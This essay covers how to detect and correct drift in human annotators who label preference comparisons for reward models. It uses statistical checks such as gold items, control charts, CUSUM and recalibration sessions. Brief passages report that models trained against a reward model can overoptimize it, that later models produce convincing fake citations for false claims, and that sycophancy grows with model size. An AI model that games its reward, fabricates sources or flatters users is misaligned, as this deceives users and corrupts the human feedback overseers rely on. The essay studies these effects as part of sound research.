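Newly recruited annotators have not spent months reading the models' outputs, so comparing them with the existing annotators can show whether the work has changed how the existing group judges responses. The comparison is fair only if the developer recruits and trains the new annotators as it did the first group. Both groups could judge the same anchors, which are pairs of responses of about equal quality.

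| Annotators | When they judged the anchors | Chose the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | Their second week, in spring | 50% |
| Original group | Autumn | 62% |
| New recruits | Their second week, in autumn | 53% |

The three-point difference between the two groups of beginners could reflect chance, different recruits, or a change in public taste as more people use AI systems. The other nine points appear only in people who have worked through the campaign. This comparison fails if the recruits learn the job from long-serving colleagues or from recently labelled examples. They would then start at about 62%, and the developer would wrongly attribute the drift to public taste.

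An independent expert panel can help detect shared drift if it has not received the same feedback, tools or outputs as the annotators and its own standard is stable. In the thesis *Interobserver variation in recording behavior*, twenty-six observers coded videotapes of four kindergarten boys, and their records were compared with judgments on which five professionals had independently agreed. Where this standard showed none of the behaviours occurring, observers still recorded some, most often those they had said they would reward. If everyone on a team approved of the same behaviours, their records would agree and still be wrong, and a panel could expose the error. The study did not follow observers over time. To learn whether such a bias had grown, a developer would need to consult the panel at least twice.

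Verifiable outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests, do not depend on anyone's taste. However, annotators may drift only on matters that cannot be checked, such as tone, while still judging code accurately. Exams offer a parallel because, unlike essays, multiple-choice questions have a fixed answer key. When Liao et al. linked two tests through multiple-choice questions alone, the bias for most candidates was smaller than with old, unrevised essay marks, but the error was still more than half a point on the test's raw scale.

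A reward model frozen on early data predicts what the early annotators would have chosen, even for responses they never saw. If it predicts that people will choose the longer response in 55% of new comparisons, and they choose it in 66%, the annotators may have drifted, or the frozen model may be wrong about responses unlike those in its training data. The risk of such errors is greatest when the newer language model was trained to score well on the same reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite simulations by Gao and colleagues in which such training kept raising the learned reward after the true score, which came from a larger reward model, had begun to fall.

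The developer can test this by having the early models produce new responses. If the gap between prediction and choice is 11 points for responses from both the old and new models, the annotators have probably changed. If the gap appears only for the new models' responses, either the frozen model has failed or those responses have some quality that affects people differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that held-out labels from affected annotators contain the same bias as the training labels, so the developer can't use test data from the current workforce to tell which explanation is right.

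Donoghue and colleagues note that their warning about uneven samples also applies when one group of markers, or a scoring engine, produces the first scores and a different group judges a selection. A developer who uses the frozen model's scores to choose which pairs people judge therefore has to reweight the results. Reweighting corrects the expected value of the test statistic, but the usual cut-offs for significance may still be wrong.

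A fixed AI judge gives a stable reference if the developer controls its weights, prompt and settings. A judge hosted by another company may change without notice. Even an unchanged judge has its own preferences, which matter more once the outputs it compares change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a judge's labels can reflect the style of its own responses, and that a model trained on those labels can adopt that style. Later models would then suit the judge better, and human annotators who had not changed would seem to be drifting away from it. Real drift could also go undetected when annotators consult the same AI system that serves as the judge, because both would then move together.

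### Keeping some annotators from the suspected cause

A developer who controls the suspected cause of drift can get the best evidence by introducing it to different annotators at different times. Suppose a developer wants to give 20 annotators an AI assistant that summarises both responses. It gives the assistant to ten of them, chosen at random, in week 5 and to the other ten in week 9. All 20 judge comparisons from the same queue throughout.

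| Share choosing the longer response | Weeks 3–4, nobody has the assistant | Weeks 7–8, only the early group has it | Weeks 11–12, everyone has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 52% | 64% | 65% |
| Late group | 51% | 55% | 63% |

Between the first two periods, the early group's share rose by 12 points and the late group's by four. The late group's rise happened without the assistant, perhaps because the responses changed. Subtracting it from the early group's rise gives a difference-in-differences estimate of the assistant's effect, 12 − 4 = 8 points. This method does not require repeated comparisons, because any change in the models or prompts affects both groups. In log-odds, the effect is about 0.33, which is also the rise in b if the responses are equally good and differ by one unit of length.

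The late group then provides a second estimate. Its share rose by eight points after it got the assistant, while the early group's rose by one, a difference of seven points. Two similar estimates from different dates make a coincidence less likely. The second estimate assumes that the assistant's effect on the early group had levelled off by week 8.

Both estimates assume that the two groups would have changed equally without the assistant. Random assignment makes this true on average, but with ten people in each group, the changes could still differ by chance. The analyst should treat each person's change as one observation rather than treat thousands of labels as independent. If individual changes have a standard deviation of eight points, the standard error of the first estimate is about 3.6 points, so the eight-point estimate is suggestive but far from precise.

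Annotators also talk to each other, so the early group may pass on what it has learned from the assistant. The late group's preferences would then start to change too, and the estimated effect would shrink. Assigning whole teams to the early or late group prevents this but leaves fewer units to compare. The 1,000 annotators in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration form only five groups of 200, which is too few for a convincing comparison.

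The same schedule works for new guidelines, a new reviewer, or exposure to a new model. For exposure, the late group keeps comparing the old model's responses while the early group switches to the new model's. Because the groups then see different material, both have to judge a common set of comparisons before and after the switch. Developers should not expose annotators to distressing content just to measure its effect. They can instead introduce a protection, such as a limit on disturbing prompts, in one group before the other and check whether the first group's preferences shift back.

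A staggered design measures the effect of one cause. Both groups rose by four points, and some of that rise could be shared drift from another cause. Checking this would require anchors or another outside reference.

### When the outputs mislead annotators

Annotators can also start making new errors while their standards stay the same. Suppose they have always trusted responses with detailed citations, so that citations add 1.5 to the log-odds of a response being chosen. This habit did no harm with early models, which rarely cited anything. A later model produces convincing fake citations for false claims. If the accurate response is otherwise better by 1 in log-odds, but only the false one has citations, the log-odds of choosing the accurate response are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

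| | Old anchors, early | Old anchors, late | New outputs, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators have come to like length (b rises to 0.6) | 73% | 60% | 60% |
| Annotators are misled by citations | 73% | 73% | 38% |

The figures are the chances of choosing the better response, which is one unit shorter than the other in the first row and equally long in the second. By the definition used here, the second row isn't annotator drift, because people still judge the same material in the same way, but the result can be worse for the reward model. Anchors made from old outputs contain no invented citations, so a developer relying on them would conclude that nothing was wrong. New recruits probably wouldn't help either, since they may trust citations just as much.

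Some evidence suggests that people reward qualities that compete with accuracy, and that newer models may show more of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to affirm a user's beliefs even when a more truthful answer is available. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Perez and colleagues observed that sycophancy tends to increase with model size. An annotator whose preference for agreement stays constant could therefore make more errors as models get larger. Neither finding shows whether annotators believed the agreeable answers or simply enjoyed them, and neither study gave the same people outputs from successive models.

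To find such errors, a developer needs current outputs that someone has checked by a more reliable method than the annotators use. For example, experts could trace every citation in a sample of new responses, and the developer could then count how often annotators had chosen a response with a false citation. To test whether annotators were misled or their tastes changed, the developer can randomly give half of them the results of the source check before they choose. If false citations were misleading annotators, the informed half should choose the accurate response more often than the other half. If informed annotators still choose the longer response despite knowing that it contains an error, the problem is more likely to be the weight they give to length.

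## How many check items does detection take, and how long?

Workers in CIFAR-10H had to answer at least eight of ten attention checks correctly to pass. A worker with 90% accuracy would pass 93% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy would still pass 68% of the time. Ten checks can expose a worker who has stopped trying, but not a moderate decline. Mou and colleagues report that the worker whose accuracy collapsed after about 120 images still got six of the ten right.

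### One test against a known score

Suppose an annotator normally answers 90% of gold items correctly, and this falls to 80%. The number of gold answers needed to detect the fall is

n = [z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ is the new one. The constant z_α sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The constant z_β sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real fall, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The calculation is (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² / 0.1², or about 86 items. A steady annotator would make eight or nine errors in 86 items, and about 15 would trigger the alarm.

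| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Gold items needed | Total work if one item in ten is gold | Time at 30 gold items a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86 | 860 | 3 weeks |
| 85% | 316 | 3,160 | 11 weeks |
| 88% | about 1,860 | 18,600 | over a year |

Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of items needed, because the formula divides by the square of the fall. The test assumes that the developer knows the old accuracy exactly. If the developer has to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 199 items in each period.

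In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred. That is enough to detect a ten-point fall but not a five-point one. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) calculates the best number of known-answer items for a different purpose, which is to make combined estimates of quantities such as prices as accurate as possible. Each extra known item improves the estimate of a worker's bias but leaves less time for the real questions. When the developer scores workers on the known items alone, the best number is roughly the square root of the total number of items each worker answers.

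For an annotator who makes 12,000 comparisons in twelve weeks, the square-root rule gives about 110 gold items, or nine a week. At that rate, collecting 86 gold items would take more than nine weeks. The rule assumes that an annotator's bias never changes, so it gives too few gold items for detecting drift.

### Control charts

A developer who tests after a fixed number of items may wait weeks for the result. Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, instead compare each new measurement with the usual range. *Statistical process control* (2024), an introduction for healthcare, distinguishes variation that belongs to the process from variation with a special outside cause. The two need different remedies. If an annotator's weekly scores vary only by chance, for example, asking them to explain a bad week achieves nothing.

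The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, has a centre line at the expected value and limits usually set three standard deviations above and below it. For 30 gold items a week at 90% accuracy, the standard deviation is 5.5 percentage points and the lower limit is about 74%, so eight or more errors in a week trigger an alarm. An annotator whose accuracy has fallen to 80% makes that many errors in only 24% of weeks, so detecting the drop takes about four weeks, or 125 gold items, on average.

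Testing organisations have used these charts for human marking. *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings* (Omar, 2010) introduced Shewhart charts for the mean and standard deviation of marks. The standard deviation chart could reveal a marker who stops using the ends of the scale even if their average stays the same. The equivalent for preference data would be a chart of how often an annotator calls one response "significantly better".

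*Quality Control Charts in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues, 2011) describes how Maryland's state testing programme used charts on a larger scale from 2001. Each year, markers rescored a sample of the previous year's papers. Analysts charted 11 kinds of statistics comparing the two sets of markers, for each of 18 combinations of grade and subject, and sent the state's advisers only the charts that had gone out of range. All the charting, which also covered other parts of the tests, cost less than $20,000 a year.

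Schafer and colleagues reproduce five out-of-range charts, but these cover test scores and reliability rather than the comparison of markers, so they do not show whether the method caught drift. In response to the alarms, the advisers judged one change desirable, dismissed another as mild and isolated, and decided to keep watching a third.

Maryland's limits were also uncertain because most of the data began in 1996, which left about five earlier values for each chart. A steady, normally distributed measure would cross exact limits about 0.3% of the time, but would cross limits estimated from five values about 5% of the time, or about ten false alarms a year across 198 charts. A developer who sets an annotator's limits from the first five weekly scores would have the same problem.

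*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains that Shewhart charts are slow to detect small shifts. Extra rules can speed them up, such as an alarm after seven consecutive points on the same side of the centre line, but they also cause more false alarms. The chapter recommends charts that combine past observations. One is an exponentially weighted moving average:

new average = λ × latest result + (1 − λ) × old average

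If λ is 0.02, the newest gold answer counts for 2% of the average, and older answers count for progressively less. After accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the average typically takes about 70 gold items to fall three-quarters of the way to 80%.

### The cumulative sum, step by step

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence that accuracy has fallen. An error is twice as likely at 80% accuracy as at 90%, so each error adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. A correct answer is slightly less likely at 80%, so each one adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12. The score can't go below zero:

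S_new = max(0, S_old + step)

Without that floor, an annotator with a long good record would build up a large negative score, and a later decline would have to cancel it before the alarm could sound. With the alarm threshold at 3, five errors with no more than three correct answers among them are enough to trigger the alarm. One error followed by six correct answers returns the score to zero.

At 80% accuracy, the average step is 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.044. Dividing 3 by 0.044 gives roughly 70 gold items before the alarm, or 700 items of work if one in ten is gold. This estimate is too high because it leaves out the score's floor at zero. An exact calculation with the floor gives about 53 gold items, or 530 items of work.

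A steady annotator will also eventually reach 3 by chance. The same calculation with 90% accuracy gives the average interval between these false alarms.

| Alarm threshold | Average delay after a fall to 80% | Average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 gold items | 180 gold items |
| 3 | 53 | 630 |
| 4 | about 74 | about 1,800 |

Each extra point on the CUSUM's threshold adds about 21 gold items to the detection delay but makes false alarms roughly three times rarer. At 30 gold items a week, a threshold of 3 gives a delay of just under two weeks and one false alarm per annotator every 21 weeks. Much of the CUSUM's advantage over the Shewhart chart at this threshold comes from accepting more false alarms. If the developer raises the threshold until false alarms are as rare as on the Shewhart chart, the CUSUM takes about 90 gold items to detect drift, compared with 125 for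 the Shewhart chart.

The steps above are calculated for a fall in accuracy to 80%. If accuracy falls only to 85%, the steps for errors and correct answers nearly cancel out, so the alarm takes about 120 gold items to go off. A developer who mainly wants to catch small declines should calculate the steps for 85% instead and choose a new threshold.

Machine-learning researchers often call the CUSUM the Page-Hinkley test. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that quality engineers take the baseline from a target or a preliminary set of data, while drift-detection researchers set it differently. Some software uses the average of all the data so far, so a slow decline also lowers the baseline and may never set off the alarm.

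A fixed baseline can also be wrong. An estimate of accuracy from 100 gold items has a standard error of about three percentage points. If the developer assumes 90% but the annotator's steady accuracy is 87%, false alarms will come about every 220 gold items instead of every 630.

### Monitoring many annotators at once

If a developer tests 100 steady annotators every week at the 5% level, about five will fail by chance each week, and 99% of weeks will have at least one false alarm. Over twelve weeks, that makes about 60 false alarms.

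The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 100 tests, so it flags an annotator only if their p-value is 0.05% or less. This limits the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5%, but detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then takes 191 gold items instead of 86. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It finds the largest k for which the kth-smallest p-value is no greater than 5% × k/100, and flags the annotators with the k smallest p-values. For example, it flags five people only if the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.25% or less. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of a week's flags will be false, counting a week without flags as zero.

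Neither correction covers repeated testing from week to week. With a CUSUM, the developer can instead set the threshold according to how many false alarms the team can investigate. If 100 annotators each answer 30 gold items a week, their 3,000 answers produce nearly five false alarms a week with a threshold of 3 and fewer than two with a threshold of 4. The developer can also keep the lower threshold and give everyone it flags 60 new gold items before taking any action. Five false alarms would then require 300 extra answers, a tenth of the weekly total.

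Pooling answers across annotators makes shared drift much easier to detect. With 3,000 gold answers, the standard error of the overall accuracy is about 0.55 percentage points, so a shared fall of two points would stand out within a week. But if one annotator's accuracy falls by ten points, the overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. The developer therefore needs a pooled chart as well as individual ones.

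The pooled answers also have to come from many different gold items. If all 100 annotators see the same 30 items in a week, and the key is wrong for one of them, overall accuracy will drop by about three points. The standard error of 0.55 doesn't include this risk, because it treats the 3,000 answers as independent.

### Expert checks and repeated comparisons

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many checks a developer needs on ordinary preference comparisons, where careful people may disagree. In its model, an annotator considers a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. When careful, the annotator chooses response A as often as the general population would. The developer wants to tell an acceptable η, such as 95%, from an unacceptable one, such as 80%.

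The researchers first considered an expert who inspects n of the annotator's labels. For any possible test, the two error rates, passing a careless annotator and failing a careful one, add up to at least

½ × e^(−nD)

D measures how different the labels of careful and careless annotators look. It is small when most comparisons are close, because careful choices then look much like guesses. Bringing this minimum down to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 inspected labels on three of the study's four preference datasets. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. The researchers consider weekly inspection on this scale infeasible for annotators who produce 1,000 labels a week. A company that could pay experts to inspect that many labels could hire them to do the labelling instead.

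Their alternative is to have annotators repeat some comparisons without an expert. For both methods, the chance that two answers match is

(1 + cη) / 2

A larger c means each check provides more information. For expert checks, c depends on how clear the comparisons are and how well the expert's preferences match the annotator's. For repeats, c is 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that a careful annotator's second answer is effectively a new guess. Repeats are more informative than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than c for expert checks, and Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small.

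That expectation determines the result. The table applies the sample-size formula to a fall in η from 100% to 80%.

| Check | Match rate before and after | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, when people split 73% to 27% on every comparison | 60.7% and 58.5% | about 4,100 |
| Repeat, δ = 0.1 | 95% and 86% | 64 |
| Repeat, δ = 0.64 | 68% and 64.4% | about 1,300 |

The last row uses the 68% self-consistency that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found after three days, and assumes all those participants were careful. If annotators in a real campaign are that inconsistent, repeats are still better than this expert, but detection takes more than a few of them.

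The model doesn't include any annotator preference for length or other features. An annotator who always picks the longer response would match their first answer every time, and the developer would conclude that η was high. The model also keeps η constant, so the calculation gives the number of checks needed to measure carefulness in one period. To detect drift, the developer would have to repeat the measurement in each period and look at the direction of the changed answers.

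Liu and colleagues also studied how to pay annotators based on these checks. They measured how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe η directly. With a bonus for passing a threshold, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. With pay that rises steadily with the share of matching answers, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with a bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay. These results assume that annotators dislike financial risk and choose their effort deliberately. Paying for matching answers could also encourage annotators to adopt a simple, easily repeated rule, such as always choosing the longer response.

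### Dividing a tenth of the work

Suppose 20 annotators each make 1,000 judgments a week, and the developer can use 10% of them for checks. That gives 400 checks per annotator over four weeks, or 8,000 in total. The developer could set aside 4% of all judgments for gold items, 4% for repeats of early comparisons and 2% for second opinions on colleagues' work. Each second opinion measures agreement for two people, so 80 per annotator give each annotator 160 comparisons that overlap with a colleague's. The developer can also train on the second opinions, so they take less work away from training data than the other checks do.

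| Check | Answers per annotator in a month | Drift of one annotator it would probably reveal | Shared drift it would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 160 | Accuracy falls from 90% to 80% | Accuracy falls by 1.5 points |
| Repeats | 160 | Weight on length, b, rises by 0.6 | b rises by 0.14 |
| Overlapping assignments | 160 | Agreement with colleagues falls from 70% to 58% | None reliably |

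With 40 gold items a week and a CUSUM threshold of 4, the fall to 80% would set off an alarm after about two weeks on average. The 20 annotators would together produce about two false alarms in the month. If the correct answer is shorter in half of the gold items and longer in the other half, the same 160 items can also reveal a preference for length, provided the wrong answers are tempting enough.

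The figures for repeats assume that the two responses in each pair are equal in quality and differ by one unit of length, and that the annotator had no preference for length at first. About half of the answers will change by chance, which leaves 80 changes per annotator for McNemar's test. If b rises by 0.6, about 65% of those changes will be towards the longer response, and the test will detect the rise about three times in four. Across all 20 annotators there are 1,600 changes, enough to detect a shared rise of 0.14, which increases the share of answers choosing the longer response from 50% to 53.5%.

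These individual results don't account for testing 20 people. With a Bonferroni correction, the month's gold items still have about 80% power, but power falls from about 90% to 61% for overlapping assignments and from 75% to 33% for repeats. If someone fails the repeat test, the developer could collect more repeats from that person rather than treat the result as proof of drift.

Gradual individual drift would also be hard to detect. If b rises by 0.05 a week, its average over the month is about 0.12 above the starting level. The pooled repeats would detect a shared rise of that size about 70% of the time, but one annotator's repeats would detect it less than 10% of the time. With one gold item in every 25 judgments, a lapse of 20 comparisons would contain less than one gold item on average, so a developer worried about short lapses would need to look at response times or place more gold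 items in fewer sessions.

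## Do recalibration sessions correct drift?

When a check reveals drift, the usual response is a recalibration session, in which annotators review examples and guidelines to restore a common standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedies for annotator drift. However, there is little evidence that such sessions work. *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics* (2023) notes that much of the literature on one set of university grading rubrics recommends group calibration as best practice without evidence that it makes grades more reliable. A session can make annotators agree more, but possibly on the wrong standard, and even a successful session doesn't correct the labels collected before it.

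### From blind judgment to retest

In a recalibration session, raters first score examples alone, because otherwise the first person to speak can set the standard for everyone. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice, describes a short version of this procedure. Before the main work, two raters independently score the same ten responses on scales from 0 to 3. They then compare scores, discuss every gap of two points or more, and agree on how to read recurring ambiguities. They also look for consistent biases, such as one rater always scoring a certain quality too low.

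A mid-campaign session also needs reference answers that experts have worked out from the current guidelines. Without them, annotators can only compare their answers with each other's. As with gold items, the examples should include both short and long correct responses.

Discussion often shows that the guidelines were unclear. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, two annotators independently labelled a pilot set, and the researchers used the disagreements to refine the guideline, repeating the pilot until agreement was stable. Annotators who have discussed their disagreements may rely on understandings they never wrote down, so the researchers then gave the guideline to two new annotators. On 30 episodes, the new pair's agreement was 0.9 for logic and 0.78 for realism, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair. This is encouraging, but the sample is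 small. To confirm that both pairs apply the same standard, a developer should also compare one pair's labels with the other's.

The last step is a retest, in which annotators work alone on comparisons the session did not cover. If they judged the discussed examples again, they could pass from memory.

### What studies of training and feedback found

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried to correct drift while markers were scoring an examination essay. They estimated each marker's severity in five successive periods and gave the results to "table leaders", who interpreted them for the markers. The markers moved towards the average severity, but the planned comparison with a control condition failed. Hoskens and Wilson attributed this to contamination through the table leaders, presumably because leaders who had seen the feedback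 also influenced markers who were meant to work without it. The study therefore cannot show that feedback caused the markers to converge. A developer would face the same problem if one team leader supervised both trained and untrained annotators.

In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019), 46 experienced markers each scored up to 630 essays from an American graduate admissions test. Calibration on the first day appeared to influence scores for at least three days of scoring, so the researchers concluded that daily calibration may be unnecessary. But experienced markers already know the standard well, and three days is a small part of a twelve-week campaign. A developer could start with weekly sessions and space them out if hidden checks show no decline between sessions.

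The format of training may matter little. In *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online...*, Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers compared three groups of essay markers. One group trained online from separate places, another trained online at regional sites, and the third trained face to face at regional sites. Each marker scored 400 essays after training. The groups did not clearly differ in the quality of their marks, but online training was considerably faster. All three groups received training, so the comparison cannot measure how much training helped.

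What annotators learn from feedback seems to matter more. In the experiments described earlier, feedback on correct answers improved accuracy, while feedback on agreement alone reduced it. The evidence is weaker still for annotators of AI outputs, because the study of 25 annotators had no comparison group without the question-and-answer session.

Training can also move everyone in the same direction. Davis (2014) analysed language-test markers' comments about their scoring. After training, all the groups mentioned topic development more often, probably because the training had included specific instructions about it. This change is an improvement if the markers had been neglecting topic development, but it is shared drift if they had already been giving it the right weight. Similarly, a session leader in preference work who keeps praising thorough answers could teach all the annotators to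 favour length.

### Why agreement rises after discussion

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge long research reports written by AI systems. Three annotators, who all had doctorates or were studying for one, independently ranked the reports for each task and then discussed any inconsistent rankings. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after these discussions. The researchers discarded tasks on which the annotators could not reach a consensus, because each report might have had different strengths.

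This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, which needs reports with a clear order, but it is weak evidence that the annotators' judgment improved. If the 85% counts only the tasks that were kept, discarding alone could explain the rise. For example, if the annotators agree on 63 of 100 tasks, removing 26 of the 37 disputed tasks raises agreement to 63 of 74, or 85%, without anyone changing their mind.

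Annotators may also defer to each other. Suppose three people each choose the better of two responses 70% of the time, with independent errors, so any two agree 58% of the time. If they discuss every comparison and always adopt the majority's answer, agreement rises to 100% and accuracy to 78%, the same accuracy the developer would have got by counting their independent votes. If they always defer to the most senior person, agreement still rises to 100%, but accuracy stays at 70%. Neither approach makes anyone better at judging the next comparison alone.

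### Testing a session with hidden anchors

To measure the effect of a session, a developer can use anchors in which the better response is the shorter one, like the gold items described earlier. The table shows two possible results for annotators who gave too much weight to length.

| | Correct when the shorter response is better | Correct when the longer response is better | Agreement between two annotators |
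|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 69% | 96% | 75% |
| After a session that removes the preference for length | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| After a session that strengthens it | 27% | 99% | 80% |

Agreement rises by about the same amount in both cases. Only the accuracy figures show that the second session made the labels worse.

The developer should hide the anchors in ordinary work before and after the session, and the session leader should not know which items are anchors. The developer can limit the effect of memory by preparing two sets of anchors of similar difficulty. Half the annotators see the first set before the session and the second afterwards, and the other half see them in the opposite order.

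The staggered schedule described earlier also works here, with some annotators attending the session a few weeks after the rest. Suppose accuracy on anchors where the shorter response is correct rises from 69% to 84% in the trained group and from 69% to 73% in the waiting group. The estimated effect of the session is 15 − 4 = 11 percentage points. With ten people in each group and 40 of these anchors per person in each period, the standard error is about 4.4 points, even if everyone within a group responds equally to the session. Retesting the trained group just before the waiting group's session shows how much of the effect has lasted.

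A change in the judges can look like an improvement in what they rate unless they also re-rate something unchanged. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves. The second wave's ideas, selected after the researchers had fitted an AI evaluator to the first ratings, scored 0.29 points higher. But participants had also rated an unchanged control idea in both waves, and subtracting each person's change on that idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points. The 95% interval, from −0.77 to 0.45, is too wide to rule out a real gain.

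Sending only the lowest scorers to a session creates another false improvement. Among 100 steady annotators with 90% accuracy, two or three will miss at least seven of 30 gold items in any given week. Their next scores will average 90% whether or not they attend. To test whether the sessions help, a developer has to choose at random which flagged annotators attend first.

### When annotators are right to change

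Using recalibration to restore the old standard is a mistake if the new one is better. Shankar and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) for changes in people's criteria caused by grading outputs. In their study, nine software developers used a tool that helps write automated checks for a language model's work. The participants had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were, even though they needed criteria to grade.

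Some participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of failure they had not expected, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, checking names that a model had extracted from tweets, at first rejected any output containing an entry that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of them twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A self-consistency check would have counted those grades in the participant's favour, although they misrepresented the participant's view.

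Later work supports this account only in part. In an experiment with *iRULER* (2026), a tool for revising texts with user-defined rubrics, participants found logical flaws in their rubrics by applying them to real writing samples. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether such changes are genuine or only a response to the particular outputs on the screen. In that study, some types of criteria became less common when people reviewed outputs, possibly because concrete examples had narrowed their attention. A developer can test a proposed criterion on outputs from other models and prompts before adding it to the guidelines.

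Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. They suggest that people regrade earlier outputs after changing their criteria, as teachers do when they revise a rubric partway through grading. For a preference campaign, this means adding a good new criterion to the guidelines with a date and version number, so that all annotators adopt it together.

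Rising expectations are harder to classify. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of visitors who voted that both responses were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the period. Individual voters also chose this option more often over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Visitors wrote their own prompts, so the responses were not identical, but the trend remained after the researchers controlled for prompt language, content and difficulty.

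In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. This looks like a change in what people expect of AI systems, and a developer might want a product to meet those expectations. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, which gives less reason to distrust old comparisons. But a growing preference for long responses could have helped the stronger model in some pairs and the weaker one in others, leaving the average flat.

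Choices alone may not show why someone's answers changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants analyzed completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and on average changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they grew tired or because they worked out what mattered most to them. The researchers conclude that distinguishing the two requires people's reasons as well as their choices. A developer could ask annotators for a one-sentence reason on a sample of anchors, then check whether a shift in choices comes with a new argument or with shorter, vaguer explanations.

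Later consequences can also justify changing a label. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that a judgment made during a conversation may mislead if the user has not yet acted on the advice. For example, an annotator who preferred a confident travel plan has good reason to reverse the label after learning that its train connection did not exist.

### Repairing labels already collected

The most direct repair is to have recalibrated annotators judge the affected comparisons again. If the budget covers only some of them, the developer should select by prompt type, date or length difference, not by which response won. Suppose drifted annotators chose the longer response in 650 of 1,000 pairs of equal quality. If recalibrated annotators rejudge all 1,000, they will choose the longer response about 500 times. If they rejudge only the 650 pairs where the longer response won, about 325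 labels will change, and the longer response will be preferred in only about 32.5% of the 1,000 pairs. The labels will then favor shorter responses more strongly than they originally favored longer ones.

Statistical correction is cheaper. An experiment in *Calibration of Essay Readers*, a report from the Educational Testing Service, distributed essays so that analysts could estimate systematic effects on the marks without having each reader mark the same paper several times. *Calibration of Essay Readers* found that adjusting the marks for these effects appeared to be more cost-effective than paying for extra readings. In comparisons, severity cancels, so the developer has to correct for the weight on length instead. With b_t as the drift at time t, estimated from anchors, and x as the length difference, the reward model trains on

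P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + b_t·x)

If annotators choose the longer of two responses 65% of the time, an ordinary reward model fits a reward gap of 0.62 between them. If anchors show that b_t is 0.6 and the responses differ by one unit of length (x = 1), the corrected gap is 0.02. The developer then leaves out b_t·x when using the reward model. A wrong estimate of b_t would introduce a new bias, so it is best to test the correction on anchors that were not used to estimate b_t.

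Chen and colleagues show that a correction for time can work on real votes. For each unchanged model, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, then used it to adjust the model's own record. After this adjustment, the average trend fell from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same by keeping several old models in the queue throughout a campaign. The method removes only drift that affects all models equally.

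When annotators rate responses one at a time, the developer can also reduce the effect of drift by choosing which ratings to combine into pairs. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) applies this method to continuous human scores of an AI agent's behaviour. It compares only scores from the same five-second window, when the person's standard has had little time to change, and treats differences below 5% of the scale as no preference. For written responses, pairing ratings from the same annotator and session would do much the same.

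Discarding a period of data is simplest when the developer knows exactly when an abrupt change occurred. Dropping four of twelve weeks with equal amounts of data increases standard errors by about 22%. It can also remove most of the data on the newest models, which the developer most needs to evaluate.

### Should old or new labels count for less?

If people's preferences have really changed, the older labels describe preferences they no longer have. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimization to this case. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), multiplies the training loss of each comparison by

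γ^(T − t − 1)

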